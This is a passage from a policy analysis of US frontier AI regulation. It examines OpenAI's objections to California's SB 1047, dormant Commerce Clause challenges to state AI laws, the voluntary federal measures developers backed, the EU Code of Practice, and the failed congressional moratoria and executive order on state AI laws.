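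Few of the 781 bills would concern frontier models, because the count covered AI-related bills of every kind. Roberts himself noted that the 18 AI laws that took effect in California in 2025 dealt with particular uses of AI, like those of many other states. Kwon had accepted state laws of that kind, so a total that includes them overstates the patchwork he was complaining about. By July 2026, three states had a comprehensive law on frontier safety.

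Evidence on the cost of complying is much thinner. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) put the cost of state AI laws at hundreds of millions of dollars, according to a summary of its article *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025). The summary gives no method for the figure, and a16z has a financial interest in the answer because it invests in AI companies. It published the article on September 2, 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, before New York amended the RAISE Act and ten months before SB 315 became law, so the figure can't be the cost of the three laws in their final form. Roberts cited a "$227 million industry in AI governance", but that is the size of a market and does not isolate what companies spend because of state laws.

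A useful estimate would exclude the safety work that developers would do anyway and the cost of having any rule at all. The legislatures of California and New York both found that the major developers already write and publish safety frameworks voluntarily, so a company that was going to write one should not count its full cost as a burden of the law. If Congress replaced the three state laws with a federal law containing the same duties, developers would still have to write frameworks, report incidents and pay auditors. They would save only the expense of dealing with three states instead of one government. That saving is the only part of the cost that counts in favor of a federal law, and neither figure measures it. Judging from the statutes, it would mostly consist of duplicate filings, fees and legal advice, which suggests a modest sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

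### Would companies leave?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, raised a related worry in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). It feared that the bill would "deter small businesses and startups" from building on open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. The three enacted laws address most of this concern because their requirements for frameworks, audits and summaries of internal risk apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller companies that train frontier models have some duties, such as publishing basic facts about a new model and reporting incidents, but the penalties in the table apply only to large developers.

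Wiener's answer about companies that move their offices still holds for large developers. New York's law, for example, applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. To escape all three laws, a developer would now have to give up its customers in three of the largest state markets. The California legislators wrote that their state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. They wrote this before SB 53 became law, so the figure doesn't measure that law's effect, but it does show that many leading companies were still in California despite its many earlier AI laws.

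OpenAI's behavior is slightly better evidence. Ten months after Newsom signed SB 53, Lehane listed the dangers of badly coordinated state laws without repeating Kwon's warning that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave. SB 53 is lighter than SB 1047, so he might still have feared that a stricter law would drive them away. A federal law would keep companies from escaping strict rules by moving to another state, but not by moving abroad, so that fear is an argument for light rules at every level of government.

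### The constitutional argument

Some opponents of state AI laws go further and argue that states have no right to pass them. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. The Supreme Court has long read this grant as also limiting the states, even when Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this unwritten limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo the law firm wrote for the American Innovators Network, an industry group, divides the doctrine into three principles. A state may not discriminate against companies from other states to protect its own. It may not regulate business conducted wholly outside its borders. It also may not impose a burden on interstate commerce that is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. Courts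 call this last principle the *Pike* test, after a 1970 case in which the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona requirement about packing and labeling cantaloupes.

The main modern case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had been kept in very small stalls. Producers in other states had sued because nearly all the farms that would have to change were outside California. The Court held that effects on other states do not by themselves make a law invalid, since in a national market the laws of any large state will influence business elsewhere.

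The justices split over the *Pike* test. The producers said compliance would raise the cost of each pig by 9.2 percent and cost the industry $290 million to $348 million. Justice Neil Gorsuch thought this was not enough, because producers could change all their farms, separate the pork meant for California or stop selling there. Two other justices who agreed with him on that point wanted to keep the test, which he would have abolished. Four dissenters would have let the producers' claim under the test proceed. The test therefore survives, but Arnold & Porter told its client that a challenger now needs "something more than mere compliance costs". Even if a16z's figure of hundreds of millions of dollars were accurate, it would not win a case on its own.

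On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) explains that the order names unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce as one ground for these suits. Cornell law professor Jed Stiglitz told Axios for *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025) that the core of the doctrine concerns discrimination, and that it is "difficult" to find a discriminatory purpose in laws about public safety. The three frontier laws treat developers the same wherever they are headquartered.

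That leaves the *Pike* test, which a16z relied on when it argued that laws like the RAISE Act impose large burdens and are unlikely to make anyone safer. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Bullock (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, called this a policy judgment that courts should leave to legislatures. Bullock noted that in *Pike* itself the Supreme Court had distinguished the Arizona rule from safety laws, where it had long accepted local regulation, and expected the leading frontier safety laws to survive. The speakers in a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause Explained* were less sure what *Ross* means, and one said such a "splintered decision" had caused a lot of confusion.

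The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* replies that AI is more interstate than pork. The argument has some force, because a farmer can raise some pigs for California and others for Texas, but a developer trains a frontier model once and then offers it everywhere. Arnold & Porter lists laws that force a company to use a single production method among the best targets for a *Pike* challenge. A state that told developers how to train their models would be more exposed to such a challenge than one that asked for documents. By this reasoning, SB 1047, which imposed duties before training, would have been easier to attack than SB 53.

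*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* (2026), an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that companies can usually adapt to each state's rules. In the 1990s, a federal court struck down a New York law on adult content because websites could not tell where their visitors were. Online services can now locate their users, so the essay concludes that differing state rules are not in themselves a constitutional burden. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* (Texas Law Review) likewise makes the validity of state internet laws depend partly on whether a service can reliably locate its users.

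A frontier developer can use location technology to block users in Illinois, but it cannot give them a model trained more safely than the one everyone else uses. This limit hardly matters for the three enacted laws, because publishing a framework and reporting an incident do not require a different model. It matters more for developers that release models for download, since they cannot control where people use them. Arnold & Porter thought a law would be more vulnerable if a company had no way to keep its product out of the state, though it was unsure how courts would treat free and open-source models.

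Some critics of state regulation would prefer a different doctrine. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, has published a proposal for an "obstruction doctrine", under which courts would ask whether a state law undermines the conditions for a functioning union. The proposal presents this change as more important now that *Ross* has narrowed the older rule, which suggests that the older rule is not a reliable way to strike down state AI laws.

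A court can strike down a state's audit requirement but cannot replace it with the federal rules that Kwon asked for. If the Justice Department won its cases before Congress acted, developers would have fewer duties than before.

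## What federal rules did developers support in 2024 and 2025?

If OpenAI objected only to a state making the rules, it should have welcomed similar federal rules. This is fairly easy to test because Kwon's letter listed five federal measures as signs of progress: President Biden's executive order on AI, the voluntary commitments of 2023, and three Senate bills that OpenAI had endorsed. Only the executive order put binding duties on frontier developers, and President Trump rescinded it five months after Kwon wrote.

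### The five measures in Kwon's letter

Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. Under the order (Federal Register, 2023), the Commerce Department had to require regular reports from companies that were developing very powerful models or intended to. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the figure SB 1047 later used. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

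A company had to tell the government about its training plans and how it protected its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to copy the model. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous. Those tests covered whether the model could help with biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities, or copy itself.

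These duties were legally binding, but they only required companies to report. The order based them on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. Until the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, issued guidance on testing, a company had to hand over the results of whatever tests it had done on these dangers, so a company that had done few tests would have had little to report. The reports went to the government, not the public, and the reporting rules did not give any official the power to stop a release.

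A new president could also cancel the order without Congress's approval. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal it, and Trump did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kwon couldn't have known who would win the election, but he was asking California to rely on a measure that one of the two major parties had already promised to repeal.

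Kwon also misdescribed the executive order. He wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" it and that it "included a series of voluntary commitments". Companies do not sign executive orders, and the commitments came three months before this one, as he correctly said elsewhere in the letter. The error was probably a drafting slip, but it made the only mandatory item on his list sound voluntary.

The commitments overlap substantially with SB 1047. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts red-team major new models, to protect unreleased weights, and to publish reports on each model's abilities, limits and safety tests. The promises applied only to models more powerful than any then available. The Biden administration called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the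 companies intended to keep them until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" took effect. The White House was clearly thinking of federal regulations, since it promised to pursue bipartisan legislation, but the wording would also allow a state law to replace the commitments.

The remaining three measures were bills. Kwon cited them as examples of "a series of bills to regulate frontier AI models", which overstates what they would have done. The most relevant was the Future of AI Innovation Act, which Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, introduced in April 2024 with sponsors from both parties. It would have permanently established the US AI Safety Institute in law and directed it to help companies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. According to McKay in *OpenAI Backs Three Key Senate AI Bills*, OpenAI endorsed the bill that July, days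 after joining Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others in a letter asking Congress to authorize the institute.

The committee's version of the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) explicitly ruled out regulation by the institute, and the section creating the institute gave its leadership no new enforcement authority. A separate testing program would have offered developers "the opportunity to voluntarily test" their models, without requiring anyone to disclose information.

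The other two bills were even less related to SB 1047. The CREATE AI Act would have set up a national resource to give researchers and students access to computing power and data. The NSF AI Education Act would have funded scholarships and fellowships in AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *NSF AI Education Act Summary*. OpenAI had good reasons to support both bills, but neither would have required developers to make their models safer.

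The table compares the main duties in SB 1047 with the three federal measures that dealt with safety.

| Duty in SB 1047 | Biden's executive order | Voluntary commitments | Future of AI Innovation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities before release | Report test results to the government | Promised for major new models | Testing available to developers who want it |
| Protect models from theft | Report the protections in place | Promised for unreleased weights | Voluntary security guidance |
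| Publish a safety protocol | None | Promise to publish testing and safety procedures | None |
| Be able to shut a model down | None | None | None |
| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | None | None | None |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | None | Outside testers, but no check on compliance | None |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | None | General promise to work toward sharing information on risks | None |

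OpenAI supported federal measures on testing and security. But none of the measures on Kwon's list would have stopped a developer from releasing a dangerous model or required a developer to admit an auditor. The former employees had good grounds to call these measures "woefully inadequate" substitutes for the bill.

Congress passed none of the three bills in 2024. The Senate placed the CREATE AI Act on its calendar that December, the last action BillTrack50 records for it, and AGORA's *NSF AI Education Act of 2024* (2024) lists the education bill as defunct. House members reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in April 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025), and MeriTalk reported that senators followed a year later. In July 2026, an opinion article in Fortune (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. According to Axios'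 *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026), senators also revived the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026, and the new version would have CAISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute, write voluntary standards with industry.

Cantwell later said that her committee had approved seven AI bills in 2024 but that they "kind of got stuck in the lame duck", the weeks between the election and the new Congress. She blamed Ted Cruz of Texas, then the committee's senior Republican, for not being ready to negotiate. At a hearing in May 2025, Cruz compared government guidance on best practices to "something out of Orwell" and complained that many companies had "foolishly" supported such paternalism.

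OpenAI and other companies had backed federal measures that a powerful senator considered excessive, so their support was not merely symbolic. But this history also weakens OpenAI's case. If Congress could not pass voluntary standards with sponsors from both parties, it was very unlikely to pass mandatory audits soon, so Kwon was asking California to give up more by waiting than if federal rules had been likely.

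### What voluntary testing achieved

Developers can reasonably argue that voluntary measures did some good. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept the 2023 promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company used outside red-teamers, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent. The other large frontier developers, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, all scored at least 60 percent.

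The average was only 53 percent, though, and Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, scored 13 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies, including Meta, scored zero. These figures are hard to interpret because the companies had never promised to publish their security practices, so a zero could mean weak security or just a lack of disclosure. That uncertainty is itself a problem with the commitments, because nobody had created a way to monitor whether companies kept them, as Wang and colleagues pointed out.

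OpenAI also let the government test its models. On August 29, 2024, eight days after Kwon's letter, the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. That December, the institute and its British counterpart published the results of tests they had run on OpenAI's o1 model before its release. SB 1047 would not have required such government testing for dangerous abilities. A state audit would have checked whether the developer followed its own protocol, and government testers with access to secret information can find dangers that such an audit would miss.

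Voluntary testing also has practical advantages. Methods for testing models were still new in 2024, and a law that required a particular one could have gone out of date quickly. Companies may also share more with a testing body that can't fine them. Kwon could have argued on these grounds that the country should learn how to test models before making tests compulsory.

But SB 1047 already allowed for much of this, because it let developers design their own tests and required them to consider the federal institute's guidance. An agreement that a company can leave at any time offers the least protection if a test finds something alarming just before an expensive release. OpenAI's strong score suggests that it would have found many of the bill's duties easy to meet, but the score is a much weaker reason to leave the other companies without any duties.

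OpenAI also had stricter federal ideas it could have supported. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent federal body would license the developers of advanced models, much as Altman had suggested to Blumenthal's subcommittee that May. The framework was an outline, so OpenAI had no bill text to endorse. But Kwon could have named it in his letter as the kind of federal law OpenAI wanted, and he didn't.

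Lobbying records don't show which federal rules developers supported, because lobbyists have to report the subjects and bills they worked on but not which side they took. OpenAI disclosed spending about $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Those totals are equally consistent with a company asking for strict federal rules and one trying to prevent them.

### The filing of March 2025

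By early 2025, Biden's reporting rules were gone. The Trump administration then asked the public to help write an AI Action Plan. One aim was to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies, according to NITRD, the federal office that posted the 10,068 responses. This gave OpenAI a chance to describe the federal rules it had told California to wait for.

Chris Lehane, then the company's vice president of global affairs, sent its proposals on March 13. The first section of Lehane (2025) is titled "Preemption: Ensuring the Freedom to Innovate". He proposed that the Commerce Department work with AI companies on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", perhaps through a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute. The government would learn about new capabilities and risks, test models at secure federal sites and coordinate technical standards. Companies that took part would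 get classified information about threats, an easier path to government contracts and protection from some legal liability.

They would also get "preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". Lehane gave SB 1047 as an example, although Newsom had vetoed it almost six months earlier. According to Insurance Journal, Lehane said in an interview that part of the incentive to volunteer should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff", which he expected to be much worse than the federal process.

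If California had enacted SB 1047 and Congress had then adopted Lehane's plan, a developer that joined the partnership would no longer have had to undergo an annual audit, publish a safety protocol or report each serious incident under California's law. In return, it would have given the federal government some access to its models, on terms that Lehane did not specify. He did not name any test that participants would have to pass or propose letting the government delay a release. Developers that stayed out would still have had to obey California's law, so those that wanted to avoid it would have had a strong reason to join.

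This differs from what people usually mean by federal regulation. A federal ceiling replaces the states' duties with national ones, while Lehane's plan would have replaced them with a partnership that had no stated minimum, and only for companies that chose to join. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to the filing that preemption "will require an act of Congress", so it was asking for a federal law. But the binding parts of that law would have limited what states could require and what companies could be liable for, and the filing proposed no binding safety duty for developers.

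A more charitable reading is that Lehane wanted some federal testing and sensibly asked for the version he thought he could get. He was writing to an administration that had just scrapped mandatory reporting, and a request for licenses would probably have failed. Preemption would have been valuable to companies, and Congress could have demanded a lot in return, including serious tests. Elsewhere in the filing, Lehane wrote that developers should follow "clear, common-sense technical standards" and be "held accountable when they don't".

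Those points explain why OpenAI asked for little, but they don't justify the argument Kwon had made to Wiener. Kwon had told a legislature ready to impose binding duties that the federal government was the right body to regulate frontier models. Seven months later, his company had the federal government's attention and asked for a voluntary program. If OpenAI thought binding federal duties were unrealistic under Trump, it had a reason to reconsider its opposition to state duties.

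In the filing, Lehane also complained about a wider range of state legislation than Kwon had. The 781 bills he called a "patchwork of regulations" dealt with AI of every kind, including subjects Kwon had been content to leave to the states. But Lehane asked Congress to override only rules on frontier model security, which is close to the limit Kwon had set.

One of Lehane's arguments would also count against federal rules. He listed state AI laws among China's advantages because they are "easier to enforce with domestic AI companies" than with Chinese ones. That is true, and it would be nearly as true of a federal law. Congress has better tools than states do for keeping a foreign product out of the country, but American regulators would still find it easier to enforce a law against a company in San Francisco than against one in Hangzhou.

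### Altman's return to the Senate

Altman testified to the Senate again on May 8, 2025, almost two years after he had asked for a licensing agency. The hearing was about competition with China. He and executives from Microsoft, the chip company AMD and the computing company CoreWeave pressed for "minimal regulation and maximum government support", as Axios (2025) summarized it. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his 2023 request but noted that the 2025 hearing was about winning the AI race.

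Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the country needed NIST to set standards. "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," Altman said, according to a transcript by Cristiano Lima-Strong (2025). The other three said yes. Altman's answer was surprising because his company had endorsed Cantwell's bill on voluntary NIST standards about nine months earlier. He was replying quickly to a yes-or-no question, and "helpful" could still indicate some support. But he was the least enthusiastic of the four about the mildest form of federal involvement, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that he suggested the industry could work out the right standards and guardrails itself.

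In the remark that attracted the most criticism, Altman was rejecting mandatory government approval before release, which is different from companies testing their own models. The introduction to the transcript reports him as saying that it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. But the senator had asked a narrower question, which was how harmful it would be for America to follow Europe with a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process", according to a machine transcript on Coconote.

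Altman's remark does not conflict with SB 1047, since the bill would not have required California officials to approve models. It conflicts much more with his own 2023 proposal for an agency to license the largest AI projects, because licensing is a form of prior approval. He might distinguish a well-designed license from a heavy-handed one, but nobody pressed him on it. He had once offered federal licensing as his first choice, and he now called something very similar a disaster without explaining what had changed.

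"Of course there need to be some guardrails," Altman told the committee. He wanted legal clarity and the approach that the United States had taken to the early internet, which Cruz had praised minutes earlier as "intentionally and decisively light touch". When Cruz asked about a ten-year "learning period" in which states could not pass comprehensive AI laws, Altman said he wasn't sure what the phrase meant, but that a single, light-touch federal approach sounded great to him. He still preferred federal rules, as he had in 2023, but no longer called for them to include licenses, mandatory tests and audits.

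### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Some other developers preferred federal rules without taking OpenAI's position on state ones. Anthropic had objected to early versions of SB 1047 because they enforced detailed requirements before any harm had occurred. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a more favorable, though uncertain, view of the amended bill in a letter to Newsom dated August 21, 2024, the same date as Kwon's letter.

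In March 2025, Anthropic answered the same White House request as OpenAI. Just Security, a legal journal, compared the filings and found that Google and OpenAI explicitly supported federal preemption of state AI laws, but it did not list Anthropic among the supporters. Anthropic wanted to keep the AI Safety Institute and give it stronger legal authority to test models for national security risks. This wasn't a licensing system either, but it shows that a developer could ask the Trump administration for stronger federal testing without asking for relief from state laws in the same filing.

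That June, as Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, Amodei opposed it in the *New York Times* as too blunt. He asked instead for a national law requiring frontier developers to publish how they test their models. He wrote that this law could replace state laws on the subject, and that states could pass narrow transparency rules until it existed. In September Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53. It said that frontier safety is "best addressed at the federal level instead of a patchwork of state regulations", a view like Kwon's, but added that AI would keep advancing even without agreement in Washington.

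Amodei thus agreed that federal rules were better and should eventually be exclusive, but he still supported a state law in the meantime. Anthropic may have had its own reasons, since SB 53 mostly required things it already did and the company competes partly on its reputation for safety. But the same was largely true of OpenAI, which had the best score on the White House commitments. The federal-rules reply does not explain why OpenAI opposed state action and Anthropic supported it, because both companies preferred federal rules.

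Google's position was closer to OpenAI's. It opposed SB 1047, and in its March 2025 filing it called the regulation of frontier models "properly a federal prerogative" and asked the administration to support preemption. According to Just Security, Google also opposed mandatory disclosures that could expose trade secrets or give attackers a "roadmap" around a model's safeguards, and wanted the companies that deploy AI, rather than its developers, to be liable for misuse.

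Google backed two federal bills in 2024, the VET AI Act and the TEST AI Act, Heilweil reported for FedScoop, a news site about government technology. The VET AI Act came closer to SB 1047's audits than anything OpenAI had endorsed, because it dealt with outside checks on AI systems. But those checks would have followed voluntary guidelines, according to Congress Docket's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which describes the reintroduced bill. Google, like OpenAI, had backed a federal bill that would not have compelled it to do anything.

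Meta relied less on the argument that regulation should be federal. It releases the weights of many of its models for anyone to download, and in its June 2024 letter on SB 1047 it warned that the bill would discourage companies from doing this, since they could be liable for what other people did with the models. The same objection would apply to a federal version of the bill. Legislators can also address it more easily than a general call for federal rules, by amending the provisions that affect open models. In June 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. None of these companies waited for a binding federal law on frontier safety before supporting the moratorium.

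### Europe as a check

The European Union's AI Act applies across all 27 member countries, so OpenAI could not complain that it created a patchwork of local laws or let a local legislature make national policy. If those were OpenAI's only objections to SB 1047, it should have been fairly comfortable with strict EU rules.

In September 2022, OpenAI sent a white paper asking for lighter rules to European officials who were negotiating the EU's AI Act. *Time* magazine later obtained the paper. Some officials wanted to treat general-purpose AI systems as "high risk", which would have imposed strict requirements on transparency and human oversight. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system by itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 instead placed a smaller set of duties on the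 developers of such models, a change that OpenAI told *Time* it supported.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument. A model that writes marketing copy for one customer and screens job applicants for another is hard to put in a single risk category, and many independent experts would agree that the law should be based on how a model is used. The company also said it wrote the paper at the request of European policymakers. But the episode shows that OpenAI sometimes opposed a rule for its content, even when nobody could object to the level of government making it. Altman's threat in May 2023 to leave Europe, which he soon withdrew, suggests the same.

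OpenAI's later conduct in Europe is more favorable to the company, which was willing to accept duties there much like those it had opposed in California. On July 11, 2025, it announced that it would sign the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most powerful models are expected to write a safety framework, assess severe risks before release, report serious incidents and, in many cases, bring in independent evaluators. The AI Act's threshold for these models is normally 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 1047, and the maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

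OpenAI's decision to sign the code is better evidence that it could accept the duties than that it wanted them. Although the code is voluntary, the law behind it is binding, and the law's rules for general-purpose models took effect that August whether or not a developer signed. Signing gave OpenAI a simpler way to show that it was complying. Anthropic and Google also signed, Google with reservations, but Meta refused and said that the code went beyond the law.

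The European rules also weaken the premise of the question Altman answered in May, because they do not require developers of general-purpose models to get government approval before a release. They rely mainly on written frameworks, testing and reports, with fines for companies that fail to comply. OpenAI accepted these rules in July 2025, after they had become law. Four months earlier, in Washington, where the rules were still undecided, it had asked for a voluntary partnership.

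## Did Congress act after SB 1047 was vetoed?

By May 2026, twenty months after Newsom's veto, Congress had passed no law that put safety duties on frontier developers. Members of Congress had tried twice to stop the states from regulating AI, and President Trump had tried to do so without Congress. How far this supports the inaction charge depends partly on what a reasonable person could have foreseen in August 2024, when Kwon asked California to leave regulation of frontier models to the federal government.

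### What to expect of Congress in August 2024

Members of the House and Senate introduced more than 150 AI bills in 2023 and 2024, and none became law, according to VCU RISE, a policy institute at Virginia Commonwealth University. Kwon wrote a few months before the end of that period, and none had become law by then either.

State legislatures were much more productive. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counts 635 AI bills in 45 states in 2024 alone, of which 99 became law. (This is more than twice the number of state laws that Introl counted for the same year, probably because the two companies define an AI law differently.)

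Most of the federal bills had little to do with frontier safety. Many directed agencies to set up task forces or write reports. *Federal legislative proposals pertaining to generative AI* (2023), from IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University, notes that a president can usually create such task forces without Congress. American Action Forum's *AI Legislation Tracker* includes a bill to let AI systems prescribe drugs in states that allowed it. Another bill, listed by the law firm Steptoe, would have required callers to disclose the use of AI at the start of a robocall.

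Some bills would have bound the developers of large models. Representative Adam Schiff of California proposed that they file a list of the copyrighted works in their training data 30 days before releasing a model, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *List of AI bills before Congress* (2024). This would have protected authors rather than public safety. The federal proposal closest to SB 1047 was the licensing framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley. It would also have expanded developers' liability, as the R Street Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2023) noted, but it was only an outline. How many bills would have bound frontier developers depends on which duties one counts, but none passed.

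The reasons were mostly ordinary. Government Technology, a trade magazine, explained in September 2024 that many bills die in committee, that party leaders may not push a bill they expect to fail, and that a sponsor usually needs votes from the other party. Congress had passed AI legislation in 2020, but as part of the annual defense bill.

Kwon had some reason for hope, since a Senate committee had just approved the bills on voluntary standards, research and education. Someone who followed Congress closely in August 2024 could reasonably have expected a federal law on voluntary testing within a year or two, but expecting mandatory tests and audits that soon would have been very optimistic.

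### The ten-year moratorium

In 2025, during the next Congress, House Republicans put a moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending bill. Section 43201 would have barred states from enacting or enforcing AI-related laws for ten years, according to *Senate Passes OBBBA Without AI Moratorium, Preserving State Authority*. In the Senate, supporters tied the ban to federal funds, so a state could avoid it by giving up the money.

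The moratorium would have removed state duties without adding any federal ones. No state had a frontier safety law in force at the time, so in this area it would mainly have prevented new laws. If Congress had passed the House's version, California, New York and Illinois could not have enforced their three frontier laws until the middle of 2035. The ban also covered much more than frontier models. Tene estimated in *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* that it would have stopped more than 1,000 AI bills then before state legislatures.

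Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, argued that state regulation would impede the market's growth. A pause could also have given Congress time to write a national law before the states had written many of their own. But the moratorium would have lasted the full ten years even if Congress never passed a law on AI.

The California legislators who wrote to Congress against the ban called it "reckless, unnecessary, and likely unconstitutional", according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. They cited *Murphy v. NCAA*, a 2018 sports betting case in which the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order a state not to pass laws. Congress can still preempt state law, but only by regulating private parties or giving them rights. A ceiling does this by setting a rule for companies. A bare moratorium is harder to defend, though Congress has done something similar before.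 Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* describes how Congress, when it deregulated the airlines, also barred the states from regulating fares and routes. A court might have read the AI moratorium the same way, as giving developers a right to operate free of state AI rules.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that removed the moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from the bill, according to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025). The vote came during a 27-hour session and ended several weeks of negotiation, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. The Senate then passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50, and the vice president broke the tie.

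Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) noted that the moratorium had powerful supporters, including large technology companies and two of Trump's technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks. The 99 senators who voted to strip it must have included some who had backed it until the negotiations failed. The vote therefore exaggerates how many senators wanted states to regulate AI, and it doesn't show that any of them would have voted for a federal safety law.

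### The defense bill

Four months later, Republican leaders in the House tried again. Majority Leader Steve Scalise said in November 2025 that they wanted to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the annual defense bill, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Trump supported the idea on social media the next day. He called for "one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes and told Congress to put it in the defense bill or pass it separately.

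Scalise had not released any text, so it was unclear whether his proposal contained any standard. He described a ban on enforcement, which would again have removed duties without adding any. In his post, Trump used the language of a federal ceiling to promote what looked like another moratorium.

Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, called the proposal "a poison pill". Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology complained that it had nothing to do with defense and saw it as a sign of how much the technology industry wanted preemption. Congress left the proposal out of the final defense act.

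### Trump's order of December 2025

Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, after both attempts in Congress were defeated. It called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and repeated the argument that a patchwork of 50 state regimes makes compliance harder, especially for startups. Until Congress passed such a standard, Trump wrote, his administration had "to check the most onerous and excessive laws emerging from the States" (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025).

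The order gave federal officials several tasks:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws.
- The secretary of commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and to make the states that had them ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- Other agencies had to consider withholding grants from states with such laws, unless a state promised not to enforce them while it received the grant.
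- Two White House advisers had to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws but leave alone those on child safety, data centers and a state's own use of AI.

One other section of the order might eventually have led to a duty for developers. It required the Federal Communications Commission to consider whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, but the commission could decide against it. The order itself did not change frontier developers' duties.

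The executive order could not have removed any state AI laws, because it only instructs the president's own officials, and a president cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override state law by passing a statute, and an agency can do so through regulations only if Congress has given it that power. State AI laws would therefore stay in effect until someone successfully challenged them in court or Congress preempted them, as JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains.

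OpenAI had acknowledged much the same in its March 2025 filing, in the footnote about needing an act of Congress. National Law Review's *OpenAI's Footnote Problem* (2025) predicted that opponents of the order would quote the footnote in court. Quoting it would embarrass the company more than help the states, since judges don't base constitutional rulings on a company's policy proposals.

The administration could still use lawsuits and money against state AI laws. On April 24, 2026, the Justice Department moved to join a suit against Colorado by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It was the department's first intervention in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Colorado law dealt with discrimination by algorithms used in areas such as mortgage lending and hiring, not with frontier safety. According to Jenner &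 Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI made several arguments, including one about interstate commerce, but the department based its own complaint on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. That argument would be of little use against a law that makes developers publish safety frameworks.

xAI had also sued over a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. A district court refused to block that law, and xAI appealed. None of these accounts mentions a federal suit against California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, the two frontier laws that states had passed by then.

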